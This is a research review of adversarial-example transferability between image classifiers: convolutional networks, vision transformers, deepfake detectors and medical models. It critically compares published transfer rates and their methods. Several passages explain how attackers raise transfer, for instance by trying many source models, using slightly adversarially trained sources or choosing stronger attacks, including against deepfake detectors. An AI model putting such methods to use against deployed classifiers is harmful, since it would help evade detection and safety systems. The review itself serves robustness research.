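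They used three datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger colour photographs). On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, they compared the convolutional networks VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. They trained each architecture three times, twice from the same starting weights and once from different ones. They also used earlier versions of the source model, saved during training, as targets. They attacked 2,000 images that all the models labelled correctly, using one step or ten, with and without a randomly chosen target class. The l2 budget was 1.0 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 5.0 for STL-10.

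Most of the mistakes that transferred were the same as the source model's. The share of same mistakes was higher for models from the same family and rose almost exactly in step with the total share of fooled cases (correlation above 0.99 in all the main comparisons). It fell as the distance between the two models' boundaries grew (correlations below −0.90). The first correlation is so high partly because the total includes the same mistakes. If different mistakes stay at about 10% while same mistakes vary from 20% to 70%, the correlation is close to 1. The correlation therefore shows that different mistakes vary little from one target to another.

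Even similar models made different mistakes. On STL-10, targeted one-step attacks caused different mistakes in around 20% of cases between networks with the same architecture and starting weights. Some also occurred between a source model and an earlier version of itself. Larger perturbations made same mistakes more common, but the share of different mistakes stayed almost constant or increased.

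Waseda and colleagues showed how this happens by mapping the decision regions around individual images, on planes defined by the source model's gradient and a random perpendicular direction. Two models often had similar boundaries around the correct class but different boundaries between two wrong classes. An adversarial example that landed between the two models' versions of that second boundary made them predict different wrong classes. Such areas appeared even between versions of one network saved 20 training epochs apart.

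Attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation produced too few transfers to analyse. Their examples did not even transfer to a checkpoint of the source model from after 80 of its 100 training epochs. This is expected because such examples lie just past the source model's decision boundary.

### One perturbation with evidence for two classes

Waseda and colleagues propose that models make different mistakes because one perturbation can contain non-robust features of several classes, and models weight these features differently. Suppose two models both score a photograph 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 2 for "frog". An attacker adds one unit of a dog pattern and one unit of a frog pattern.

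| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the dog pattern | dog +3 | dog +1.5 |
| Effect of the frog pattern | frog +1.5 | frog +3 |
| New scores for cat, dog and frog | 4, 5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 5 |
| Label | dog | frog |

Doubling the perturbation raises A's scores to 8 for "dog" and 5 for "frog", and B's to 5 for "dog" and 8 for "frog", so the models still choose different wrong labels. Halving the original perturbation leaves "cat" with the highest score in both models. A stronger attack of this kind can therefore fool more models without making them agree on the wrong label.

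Changing the mixture does help. If the two patterns are perpendicular, the original perturbation has a length of √2. An attacker who puts all of that length into the dog pattern raises A's "dog" score to about 6.2 and B's to about 4.1. Both models now output "dog", though B does so by a narrow margin.

The same reasoning explains why a target may not be fooled at all. Waseda and colleagues extended the model with 1,000 noisy pixels to two classifiers. One gives steadily more weight to later pixels, and the other to earlier ones. With a class shift of 0.11 per pixel, both are about 99.9% accurate. If an attacker reverses the shift in only the first 500 pixels, the classifier that relies on later pixels is still right about 93% of the time, while the other is right only about 7% of the time.

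#### The experiment with two sets of labels

To test whether a real perturbation can contain features of two classes, the team adapted the relabelling experiment. They perturbed each training image so that two models would give it different, randomly chosen labels. On CIFAR-10, this worked on both models for 95.4% of images with a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, and for 92.0% with two ResNet-18 networks that had the same starting weights. They then trained new networks on the perturbed images, using either the first model's labels or the second's, and tested them on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 results for these two pairs follow.

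| Attacked models | Labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | those aimed at ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | those aimed at VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18 networks | those aimed at the first | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18 networks | those aimed at the second | 59.2% | 58.9% |

In most cases, both sets of labels taught the new network to classify normal images, so the same perturbations contained useful features of two classes. The exception is the ResNet-18 that scored 10.2%. Waseda and colleagues count this as better than the 10% expected by chance, but with 10,000 test images the standard error is about 0.3 points, so the result is consistent with chance. Another ResNet-18 reached only 11.0% on labels aimed at one of two attacked VGG-16 networks, while a ResNet-18 trained on the labels aimed at the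 other VGG-16 reached 63.5%. It is unclear whether ResNet-18 can't use the features in the two low-scoring cases or whether training failed.

The experiment shows that one perturbation can contain features of two classes when an attacker deliberately puts them there, but not that ordinary attacks, computed on one model, cause different mistakes in this way. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether other mechanisms contribute.

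### Why targeted attacks transfer less often

An untargeted attack can push an input into whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, often one similar to the correct class. That similarity is present in the data, so a second model has probably learned it too. A targeted attack has to reach one particular class, however distant, and Waseda and colleagues suggest that it therefore relies more on features peculiar to the source model. For a targeted attack to transfer, the second model must also score the chosen class above the other wrong classes, as well as above the correct one.

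Their tests on photographs of 100 aircraft variants fit this explanation. Untargeted attacks often caused the same mistake in both models, and when the mistakes differed, the two wrong answers tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer. With targeted attacks, the two wrong answers more often came from different manufacturers. When targeted examples made on a ResNet-18 fooled a VGG-16, the two models chose the same wrong variant in 6.0% to 9.8% of cases, depending on the attack. That is well above the roughly 1% expected by chance, so even these perturbations contained some features that both models used. The researchers regard the explanation as tentative.

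If model-specific features are the problem, attacking several source models together should help, because the perturbation then has to rely on features the models share. Waseda and colleagues made 5,000 targeted attempts on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 as the only source, then repeated them with a DenseNet-121 as a second source. They tested both sets of examples on a VGG-16. The percentages are shares of the examples that fooled the ResNet-18.

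| | ResNet-18 alone | With DenseNet-121 added |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fooled ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 3,012 |
| VGG-16 unfooled | 3,910 (85.3%) | 1,954 (64.9%) |
| VGG-16 made a different mistake | 250 (5.5%) | 216 (7.2%) |
| VGG-16 made the same mistake | 426 (9.3%) | 842 (28.0%) |

Adding the second source tripled the share of same mistakes. Selection may explain part of this increase, since the harder attack succeeded on fewer images, which may have been easier to attack in general. But the number of same mistakes also nearly doubled over all 5,000 attempts, from 426 to 842, which selection can't explain. Waseda and colleagues also report that different mistakes decreased. Their count fell, but their share of successful examples rose from 5.5% to 7.2%. The second source therefore reduced the number of unfooled cases much more clearly than it reduced disagreement about the wrong label.

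## Measured transfer between architecture families

Shared features make some transfer between architectures likely, but how much has to be measured. An early large comparison of vision transformers and convolutional networks came from Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*. They tested three groups of models:

- vision transformers (ViT), first trained on a very large image collection and then on the dataset of interest
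- Big Transfer models (BiT), which are ResNets that went through the same two stages
- conventional ResNets, without the large-scale first stage

For each ordered pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both labelled correctly and perturbed them using the source model. They tried a single gradient step, PGD and the momentum method, and reported the result for whichever fooled the target most often. The l∞ budget was 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels, and twice that for ImageNet. The rates include the few perturbed images that failed to fool the source. This has little effect on the results for PGD and the momentum method, which left every source less than 6% accurate.

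The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results. Where source and target have the same name, the target is a separately trained copy.

| Source | Target: ViT-L-16 | Target: BiT-50x1 | Target: ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 89.6% | 42.5% | 13.0% |
| BiT-50x1 | 5.7% | 100.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 5.3% | 22.5% | 85.9% |

Adversarial examples nearly always fooled a second copy of the source model but usually failed on a model from another group. Examples made on the transformer fooled BiT-50x1 more than seven times as often as examples made on BiT-50x1 fooled the transformer. CIFAR-100 had the same asymmetry, with rates of 47.6% and 15.5%.

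On ImageNet, the groups were less distinct. One of the transformers, ViT-L-16, took images 512 pixels wide.

| Source | Target: ViT-B-16 | Target: ViT-L-16 (512) | Target: BiT-50x1 | Target: ResNet-50 | Target: ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | – | 39.6% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L-16 (512) | 28.0% | – | 34.3% | 28.4% | 23.2% |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8% | 11.8% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
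| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 24.7% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |

### Why architecture alone cannot explain the rates

BiT models and ResNets are both convolutional, yet only 7.0% of the adversarial examples made on BiT-50x1 fooled ResNet-56. Even if attention caused the gap between transformers and BiT models, something else would have to explain the gap between BiT models and ResNets. Pretraining is one candidate, since the BiT models and transformers were pretrained and the conventional ResNets were not. Accuracy is another, since BiT-50x1 labelled 97.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and ResNet-56 only 92.8%.

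Models within a group did not always resemble each other either. On ImageNet, adversarial examples made against BiT-50x1 fooled a much larger BiT model 24.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as they fooled ResNet-50. Examples made against the larger BiT model fooled BiT-50x1 28.0% of the time, less often than examples made against the transformer ViT-B-16 did.

Image resolution also had a large effect. Examples made on ViT-B-16 fooled ViT-L-16 89.1% of the time when both models used images 224 pixels wide, but only 39.6% when ViT-L-16 used images 512 pixels wide. They fooled ResNet-50 more than 39.6% of the time. Resizing a perturbed image changes the perturbation, so part of the drop may come from resizing rather than from differences in what the two transformers learned.

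Mahmood and colleagues described low transfer between groups as a general trend, not a rule. Their models differ in several respects, so we can't tell from the tables how much of the trend is due to architecture. The asymmetry has also appeared in newer work. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues, whose attack combines two measures of flatness, found that every method they tested succeeded much less often from the convolutional Inception v3 to ViT-B/16 than in the opposite direction.

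### Sixty detectors that differ in one respect at a time

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated architecture from training. Their models classify a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. They trained 60 of them, one for every combination of:

- six architectures, or backbones: the convolutional ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4, and the transformers DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T
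- two kinds of pretraining: ImageNet classification or face recognition
- five training sets: swapped faces, re-enacted faces, fully synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four

The team perturbed the same 2,000 manipulated images against each detector in turn, with an l∞ budget of 8/255, so that the detector would classify them as authentic. They then tested the perturbed images on the other 59 detectors, which gives 3,540 ordered source-target pairs per attack. They counted only images that the target had classified correctly before the attack. Because there are only two classes, a fooled target always makes the same mistake as the source.

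They used AutoAttack, which combines several standard attacks, and CW–EOT, which optimises the perturbation over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise until the source detector is wrong by a set margin. Each attack fooled its own source detector more than 99.7% of the time. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and CW–EOT 19.52%.

To estimate the effect of a shared backbone, the team compared source-target pairs that shared one with pairs that did not, holding the pretraining and training data of both models fixed. They estimated the effects of the other characteristics in the same way. The table gives each increase in the success rate in percentage points.

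| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| The exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Only the family (both convolutional or both transformers) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight increases were statistically significant. Sharing a family without sharing a backbone had a small effect under both attacks. Under CW–EOT, pretraining and training data each mattered more than architecture. Mamede and colleagues suggest that models with the same backbone respond alike to small local changes, that models with the same data learn overlapping features, and that the two attacks exploit these similarities to different degrees. That would make sense if perturbations that survive rotation and noise depend less on fine details of the source. The team did not measure gradients or internal features, so this explanation is a conjecture.

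Part of the backbone effect may come from starting weights. Detectors with the same backbone and the same pretraining started from identical weights, which the design implies was the case in 40 of the 90 matched comparisons behind the backbone estimate. The pretraining estimate also includes any effect of optimiser settings and pixel scaling, which mostly differed between the two groups. The results were stable when the team left out any one backbone or training set, but the team trained each detector only once.

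These classifiers are also unusual in that many were poor at recognising types of manipulation missing from their training set. The attacked images covered all four types. A detector that correctly classifies an image with an unfamiliar type of manipulation may do so by a narrow margin, which would make it easier to fool than an accurate ImageNet model. The factors could therefore rank differently for other classifiers.

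#### Direction

The detectors did not reproduce the asymmetry between transformers and convolutional networks. Under AutoAttack, transfer from transformers to convolutional networks was 2.30 points lower than in the reverse direction, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Under CW–EOT it was 0.89 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.32 to 9.10. This interval is consistent with a moderate asymmetry in either direction, but not with one of 37 points like that between ViT-L-16 and BiT-50x1 on CIFAR-10. Transformers are therefore not better sources in general, and the earlier asymmetries probably depend on the particular models and their training.

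#### The best source for each image

The average transfer rate over sources is the success rate of an attacker who picks one source at random. An attacker who can try several sources needs only one of them to work. If three sources each fool the target on 20% of the images, with no overlap, the average is 20%, but an attacker who tries all three can succeed on 60%.

Mamede and colleagues calculated this for their detectors, counting an image as vulnerable if any permitted source, with either attack, produced a version that fooled the target. With all 59 other detectors permitted, the average success rate was 96.37%. They then excluded every source that had the target's backbone or whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images. The rate was still 64.48%, and CW–EOT alone reached 62.59%.

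This stricter test still allows the source and target to share pretraining, the most important factor under CW–EOT. It also assumes that the attacker knows which version will work. Otherwise, they would have to submit up to 60 or 80 versions of an image, depending on the target's training set, and a system that limits or monitors queries might stop them. The result suggests that averages can mislead, because a target that resists the typical source may still be fooled on most images by one source or another.

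### Medical images, patches and physical simulations

Studies in other fields report both very high and very low transfer, but several of their figures don't measure transfer between families. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) used seven attacks on four convolutional networks and three transformers, with skin, tissue, retina and chest images, but tested transfer only within each family. Average success rates between different models were 91.1% to 93.4% for transformers and 72.0% to 82.4% for convolutional networks. The researchers conclude that transformers' weaknesses are more alike than those of convolutional networks.

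The success rates barely changed with the perturbation budget, which casts doubt on this. As the l∞ budget rose 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the average rate between convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%, and that between transformers stayed between 91.4% and 92.8%. Curl and colleagues interpret this as evidence that success has little to do with perturbation size. A simpler explanation is that the models were mostly wrong before the attack. The team used networks with ImageNet weights without training them on the medical images, and counted any wrong label after the attack as a success, even if the label was already wrong.

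The similar error rates across attack sources support this explanation. ResNet-50 was wrong 72.0% to 73.5% of the time and Inception v3 81.2% to 82.4%, whichever other convolutional network the attack came from. If transfer were causing these errors, the rates should depend on the source as well as the target. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well attacks transfer between trained medical classifiers.

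In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial patches, which are conspicuous printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene. They adapted a method for fooling convolutional person detectors to four ViT-B/16 classifiers that judged whether an image showed a person. The patches made the classifiers miss from 40.04% of people, for the model pretrained on ImageNet-21k (a larger version of ImageNet), to 99.97%, for the model pretrained with DINO (a method that uses no labels). All four models had the same basic architecture, which suggests that the difference came from their pretraining.

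The researchers describe this as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they appear to have optimised a separate patch for each transformer. If so, they transferred the technique rather than the perturbation, and the results are closer to white-box success rates than to transfer rates. They also did not test random patches for comparison. Since their patches were 30% to 60% of the size of the image, some may have worked simply by covering the person. The only true test of transfer is one example, in which a patch made for one transformer lowered another's confidence from 99.35% to 30.28%.

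Low transfer can be equally hard to interpret. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four designs of neural operator, a type of network that predicts a whole physical field instead of a label. The networks predicted the pressure and flow in a heat exchanger from 102 input values, and all four had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on ordinary inputs. The attacker could change one input value, within a realistic range, and succeeded if the prediction changed by more than 30%.

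| Source | Success on the source itself | Success on the other three designs |
|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 83.0% | 2.1% to 6.4% |
| MIMONet | 12.5% | 12.5% to 25.0% |
| POD-DeepONet | 11.8% | 5.9% to 11.8% |
| NOMAD | 9.1% | 9.1% to 36.4% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses are mostly specific to each architecture. The figures support this for S-DeepONet, whose perturbations worked on it 83.0% of the time and on the others no more than 6.4% of the time. S-DeepONet reads part of its input as a sequence with a recurrent network, which makes it unusually sensitive to the last few values. Perturbations made for the other three designs rarely worked even on their own models, and those made for MIMONet and NOMAD worked more often on some other models, so low transfer from these designs is not evidence of architecture-specific weaknesses. The samples were also tiny. The percentages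 match counts out of 8, 11, 17 and 47 attacks, so the difference between 12.5% and 25.0% for MIMONet would be a single attack.

### How the test determines the result

Published transfer rates for the same pair of architectures can differ several-fold. Mahmood and colleagues' results can be compared with two benchmarks of transfer attacks, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). All three teams attacked a vision transformer with examples made on a ResNet-50 and an l∞ budget of about 16/255.

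| Study | Attack | Images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues | best of three | 1,000 that both models had right | 23.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | momentum | 1,000, without requiring that the target had them right | 14.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | momentum | 5,000 that seven different models had right | 6.2% |

The attacks were similar, so the choice of images probably matters. Images that seven models all classify correctly are likely to be far from most decision boundaries, so a perturbation of fixed size will move fewer of them across. The models' weights and attack details may also differ, and no experiment separates these causes.

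#### Errors that were there before the attack

Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a successful attack. This barely affects the success rate for an accurate target, but inflates it for an adversarially trained model, which makes more errors on unperturbed images. If such a model mislabels 350 of 1,000 unperturbed images and an attack makes it mislabel 50 more, the reported success rate would be 40%, although the attack fooled the model on only 50 of the 650 images it had labeled correctly, or 7.7%.

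Their results for an adversarially trained target look similar. Most attacks, including the weakest, fooled it close to 40% of the time, as the last column below shows. It even seems easier to fool than the undefended VGG-16 when the attack uses plain repeated steps.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Swin (transformer) | ViT (transformer) | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated steps | 36.5% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
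| Momentum | 57.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| GRA, a newer gradient-based attack | 84.6% | 70.9% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

#### The attack and the budget

In the same table, transfer depends heavily on the attack. All three methods fooled the ResNet-50 itself at least 97.5% of the time, but GRA fooled the ViT six times as often as the plain repeated-step attack did. GRA also narrowed the gap between families. The plain attack fooled VGG-16 almost five times as often as the ViT, while GRA fooled it less than twice as often.

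The ranking of attacks depends on the target. Yu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on 18 models and found many pairs of attacks whose order reversed from one target to another. One method, LinBP, skips nonlinear layers when computing the gradient on the source. Another, SGM, gives more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through skip connections. With ResNet-50 as the source, LinBP did better against the convolutional DenseNet-121 (92.9% versus 84.6%), while SGM did better against ViT-B/16 (13.4% versus 9.5%). A team that compares attacks only on convolutional targets may therefore choose the wrong one for transformers.

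Whether an attack is targeted matters even more. When Yu and colleagues ran targeted attacks, with a random wrong class as the target for each image, transfer was close to zero for most models and methods.

Larger budgets usually increase transfer, but not always. One attack in the same benchmark transferred better to convolutional networks at 16/255 than at 32/255, and the ranking of attacks also changed with the budget. Dhawan's comparison of fly and convolutional models is a more extreme case, because setting the budget in a different way reversed the order of the two families. A transfer rate measured at one budget is therefore a poor predictor of the rate at another.

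#### Fragile targets and different averages

A high transfer rate need not mean that two models are similar, since the target may be easy to fool. Yu and colleagues' tests included spiking networks (whose units send discrete pulses) that they had converted from convolutional networks. PGD examples made on a ResNet-50 had a 53.8% success rate against a spiking version of ResNet-34. Examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled the same target 57.3% of the time, even though they fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 only 10.2% of the time. If similarity were decisive, the ResNet-50 examples should have transferred to the spiking network much better than the ViT-B/16 examples did. Comparing several sources on the same target helps to show whether a high transfer rate is due to similarity or to a target that is easy to fool.

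The way researchers combine targets can change the reported transfer rate just as much. In the same benchmark, one set of examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled 9.4 of the 18 models on average, or about half. It fooled a combined model, which averages the outputs of all 18, on 36.6% of the images. Only 5.6% of the examples fooled every model, the highest such figure for any source and attack in the benchmark. The first figure is the most relevant to an attacker who faces one unknown model, and the last is relevant to one who needs a single image to fool every model.

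#### Why a low rate is not an upper limit

A transfer test measures how often one attack, run on one source model, finds a perturbation that also works on the target. A low transfer rate does not show that the target has no such perturbations. For undefended models, white-box attacks nearly always find one. In the tests by Mahmood and colleagues, the strongest white-box attacks reduced the accuracy of every transformer to zero within the same budgets that gave transfer rates as low as 5%. A better transfer method may therefore find more of these perturbations.

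Attackers can raise a low transfer rate by changing the attack, as the increase from 7.5% to 46.3% shows, or by trying more sources, which raised the rate for deepfake detectors from under 20% to over 60% even without the closest matches. They can also train the source adversarially. *Defense That Attacks*, a 2025 study, reports that adversarial examples from such sources transfer better both within and between the two main families. A low rate is therefore good evidence about the combination of source, attack and target tested, but weak evidence that the target is safe.

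## Which design and training choices bring architectures together or apart

Family labels such as "convolutional" and "transformer" predict transfer poorly because they leave out much of a network's design and all of its training. Even the first layer affects where a network is weak. Suppose this layer multiplies the pixel values x by a matrix of filters W, and let u be the gradient of the margin with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to the pixels is then

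g = Wᵀu,

which is a weighted sum of the first layer's filters, each placed where the layer applied it. An attacker who follows the gradient can therefore only add patterns built from those filters, although taking the sign of each pixel's gradient distorts them.

The first layer of a typical vision transformer applies its filters to non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the gradient can change abruptly every 16 pixels. A colour patch has 768 values, but if the first layer turns these into 384 numbers, the gradient within a patch can vary in at most 384 independent directions. ResNet-50 starts with overlapping filters of 7 by 7 pixels, so it has no such patch boundaries. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2024) point to a similar effect in video classifiers, where the design of the first layer can make every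 fourth frame especially vulnerable.

Convolution and attention may also differ in their sensitivity to spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Attention computes weighted averages, which smooth out fine variation. For example, neighbouring values that alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 average to 0. Convolutional filters can have negative weights, so they can compute differences between neighbouring values, which are small where the values change gradually. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier findings that attention suppresses high frequencies while convolution suppresses low ones, which could make the two families vulnerable to different perturbations. However, attention averages over patches, not pixels, so the fine detail within a patch depends mostly on the first layer.

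### A similarity score based on transfer

To compare many designs at once, Hwang and colleagues turned transfer rates into a measure called Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT). They take images that models A and B both label correctly and perturb each image once on A and once on B. If F(A→B) is the percentage of A's examples that fool B, the score is

SAT(A, B) = log max{c, [F(A→B) + F(B→A)] / 2},

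where log is the natural logarithm and c is a small constant that keeps the score defined when nothing transfers. If 30% of A's examples fool B and 10% of B's fool A, the average is 20 and the score is log 20 ≈ 3.0. For two identical models and an attack that always succeeds, it is log 100 ≈ 4.6.

Averaging the two directions hides differences between them. For example, Mahmood and colleagues measured rates of 42.5% and 5.7% between ViT-L-16 and BiT-50x1, which would give the same score as 24.1% in both directions. The score also counts any wrong label as a success, though the appendix to *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* shows that it correlates closely with the number of same mistakes.

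Hwang and colleagues applied the measure to 69 ImageNet models. To limit the effect of accuracy, they chose only models that were 79% to 83% accurate. They also left out models that used extra training data, distillation or unusual image sizes. They attacked 5,000 images with 50 steps of PGD and an l∞ budget of 8/255. The average score between models was 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%.

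### The first layer and the base architecture

The team described each model by 13 components, such as its first layer and its activation function. They trained a regression model to predict how similar two models were from the components in which they differed. They then shuffled one component at a time to see how much the predictions changed. The base architecture (convolutional network, transformer, MLP-Mixer, a hybrid, or a design found by automated search) mattered most. The first layer came next, followed by input resolution and the type of normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. Depthwise and grouped convolutions, which use less computation than standard convolutions, mattered little.

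Shuffling cannot fully separate the effects of components that usually occur together. Almost all the transformers used the same normalisation and activation function, so shuffling may attribute the effects of these components to the base architecture. The effect of resolution may be partly an artifact of resizing, because Hwang and colleagues resized perturbed images whenever two models needed different sizes.

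They also sorted the models into ten clusters by similarity, which suggests that the first layer is especially important. All seven models that start with separate 16-by-16 patches were in one cluster, although two are MLP-based and five are transformers. All seven that start with 4-by-4 patches were in another. ResMLP, an MLP-based design, had its 16-by-16 version in the first cluster and its 8-by-8 version in the second. A ViT-B with 32-by-32 patches was in a different cluster, made up mostly of convolutional networks.

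ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, but it clustered with transformers such as Swin-T, which computes attention within small windows. According to the component tables of Hwang and colleagues, the two networks differ in only two of 13 components, the base architecture and the use of depthwise convolution. They have the same first layer, normalisation, activation function and input resolution. Convolution and attention can therefore lead to similar weaknesses when the rest of the design matches. Similar training may also have contributed, since ConvNeXt's training recipe was close to Swin's.

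Sensitivity to different frequencies probably does not fully explain why architecture families differ. Hwang and colleagues measured similarity again on eight models with an attack limited to low frequencies, and the scores were similar to those from PGD. If families differed mainly because convolutional networks are vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations, removing those frequencies should have changed which pairs looked similar. Scores from AutoAttack and PGD also had a correlation of 0.98.

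### Training recipes compared with architectures

Hwang and colleagues then compared copies of one architecture that differed only in training. The regimes in the table differ in data augmentation, supervision and other techniques. The percentages are the transfer rates that correspond to each average score.

| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
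| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average for the 69 architectures, 2.73, is lower than all of these. Hwang and colleagues conclude that using a new architecture is a more efficient way to get a different model than retraining an old architecture.

These figures do not establish that architecture matters more than training. For ResNet-50, the score falls by 0.96 when the comparison moves from different starting weights to different training regimes, and by only another 0.54 when it moves to different architectures. For ViT-S, the two drops are 0.77 and 0.71. The 69 architectures also differ in how their developers trained them, so the second drop is not due to architecture alone. On the other hand, the training regimes varied more than the 69 models' recipes do, since they included self-supervised learning and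 training on a billion extra images. Mamede and colleagues varied architecture and training separately in deepfake detectors and found that which mattered more depended on the attack.

A network's weaknesses seem to form early in training. On CIFAR-10, a network saved after 20 of 180 epochs already scored 4.46 against its finished version, which corresponds to a transfer rate of 86%.

#### Choosing models by their score

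Less similar models made somewhat better ensembles. Across the 2,346 pairs, the correlation between a pair's similarity score and the error reduction from averaging its outputs was −0.32. Averaging five models from five different clusters reduced error by 14.11% relative to the models' average individual error, compared with 12.58% for five models from one cluster. But five randomly chosen models achieved 14.01%, so selecting models from different clusters had almost no advantage over choosing at random.

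Hwang and colleagues distilled 25 copies of a small transformer, each from a different teacher, and found that the score's relation to student performance depended on the type of teacher. Among transformer teachers, those more similar to the student tended to produce better students, though the correlation was not significant at the 5% level (0.70, p = 0.078). Among the other teachers, less similar ones tended to produce better students (correlation −0.51, p = 0.030). The team conjectures that a similar teacher is easier to imitate, while a dissimilar one keeps the student from overfitting.

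### Slightly robust source models

A small amount of adversarial training can make a convolutional network a much better source for attacks on other architectures. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) generated attacks from ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with different l2 budgets. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet images with an l∞ budget of 16/255, aiming each at a random wrong class, and counted an attack as successful only if the target model chose that class.

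| Source's training budget | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 39.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 68.9% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The best source models for attacking convolutional targets were adversarially trained with an l2 budget of about 0.1. That budget is tiny compared with the attack's own perturbation, which can have an l2 length of about 24 on an image 224 pixels wide with pixel values from 0 to 1. Transformers were easier to fool from somewhat more robust sources. With larger training budgets, success against ordinary targets declined, but success against adversarially trained targets rose substantially as the source became more robust.

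#### Robust sources and robust targets

The 2025 study *Defense That Attacks* extended the comparison to sources of several architectures. It adversarially trained 36 networks with an l∞ budget of 2/255 and compared them with ordinary versions. The transfer tests used untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, from four small source architectures to eight larger targets, each in both versions. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

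| Attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| From ordinary sources | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| From adversarially trained sources | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks on ordinarily trained targets were more effective when the source model was adversarially trained in 27 of 32 source-target pairs. Most of the exceptions were pairs of closely related models, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for attacks from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. An attacker who knows the target's architecture may therefore do better with an ordinary version of a related model, but without that knowledge an adversarially trained source would usually work better.

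Attacks transferred considerably better across families when the source models had adversarial training. Attacks from the three convolutional sources lowered an ordinary ViT-B/16's average accuracy to 52.4% when the sources had ordinary training, and to 34.7% when they had adversarial training.

Adversarial examples still transferred better within an architecture family when both models were robust. Those crafted on a robust ViT-Tiny reduced the accuracy of a robust ViT-B/16 to 6.9%, while those crafted on robust convolutional models reduced it only to 16.8–21.5%. Against robust convolutional targets, examples from convolutional models left accuracies of 5.0–12.5%, compared with 15.4–27.8% for examples from ViT-Tiny.

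### Whether robust networks become alike

One possible reason for this transfer is that adversarial training makes different architectures learn similar features. This is hard to test by comparing internal activations because different features occur together in photographs. In his blog post *a better index of similarity*, Haydn Jones gives the example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails. Most pictures of cats contain both, so the two networks' activations rise and fall together even though the networks detect different features.

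In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) separate such features with the image-inversion method that Ilyas and colleagues had used to filter training data. For example, they alter a picture of a toucan until one network responds to it as that network does to a picture of a particular cat. If the network uses only tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail. They then compare that network's responses to the altered images with a second network's. A network that relies on ears will not respond to the altered toucan as it would to the cat.

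One study of nine ImageNet architectures found an average similarity of 0.67 on ordinary photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1, but much lower similarity on inverted images. Similarity rose as the networks became more robust, and the researchers concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of features, whatever their architecture. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained ResNets and VGGs tended to treat the same pairs of images as equivalent, while an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one agreed less.

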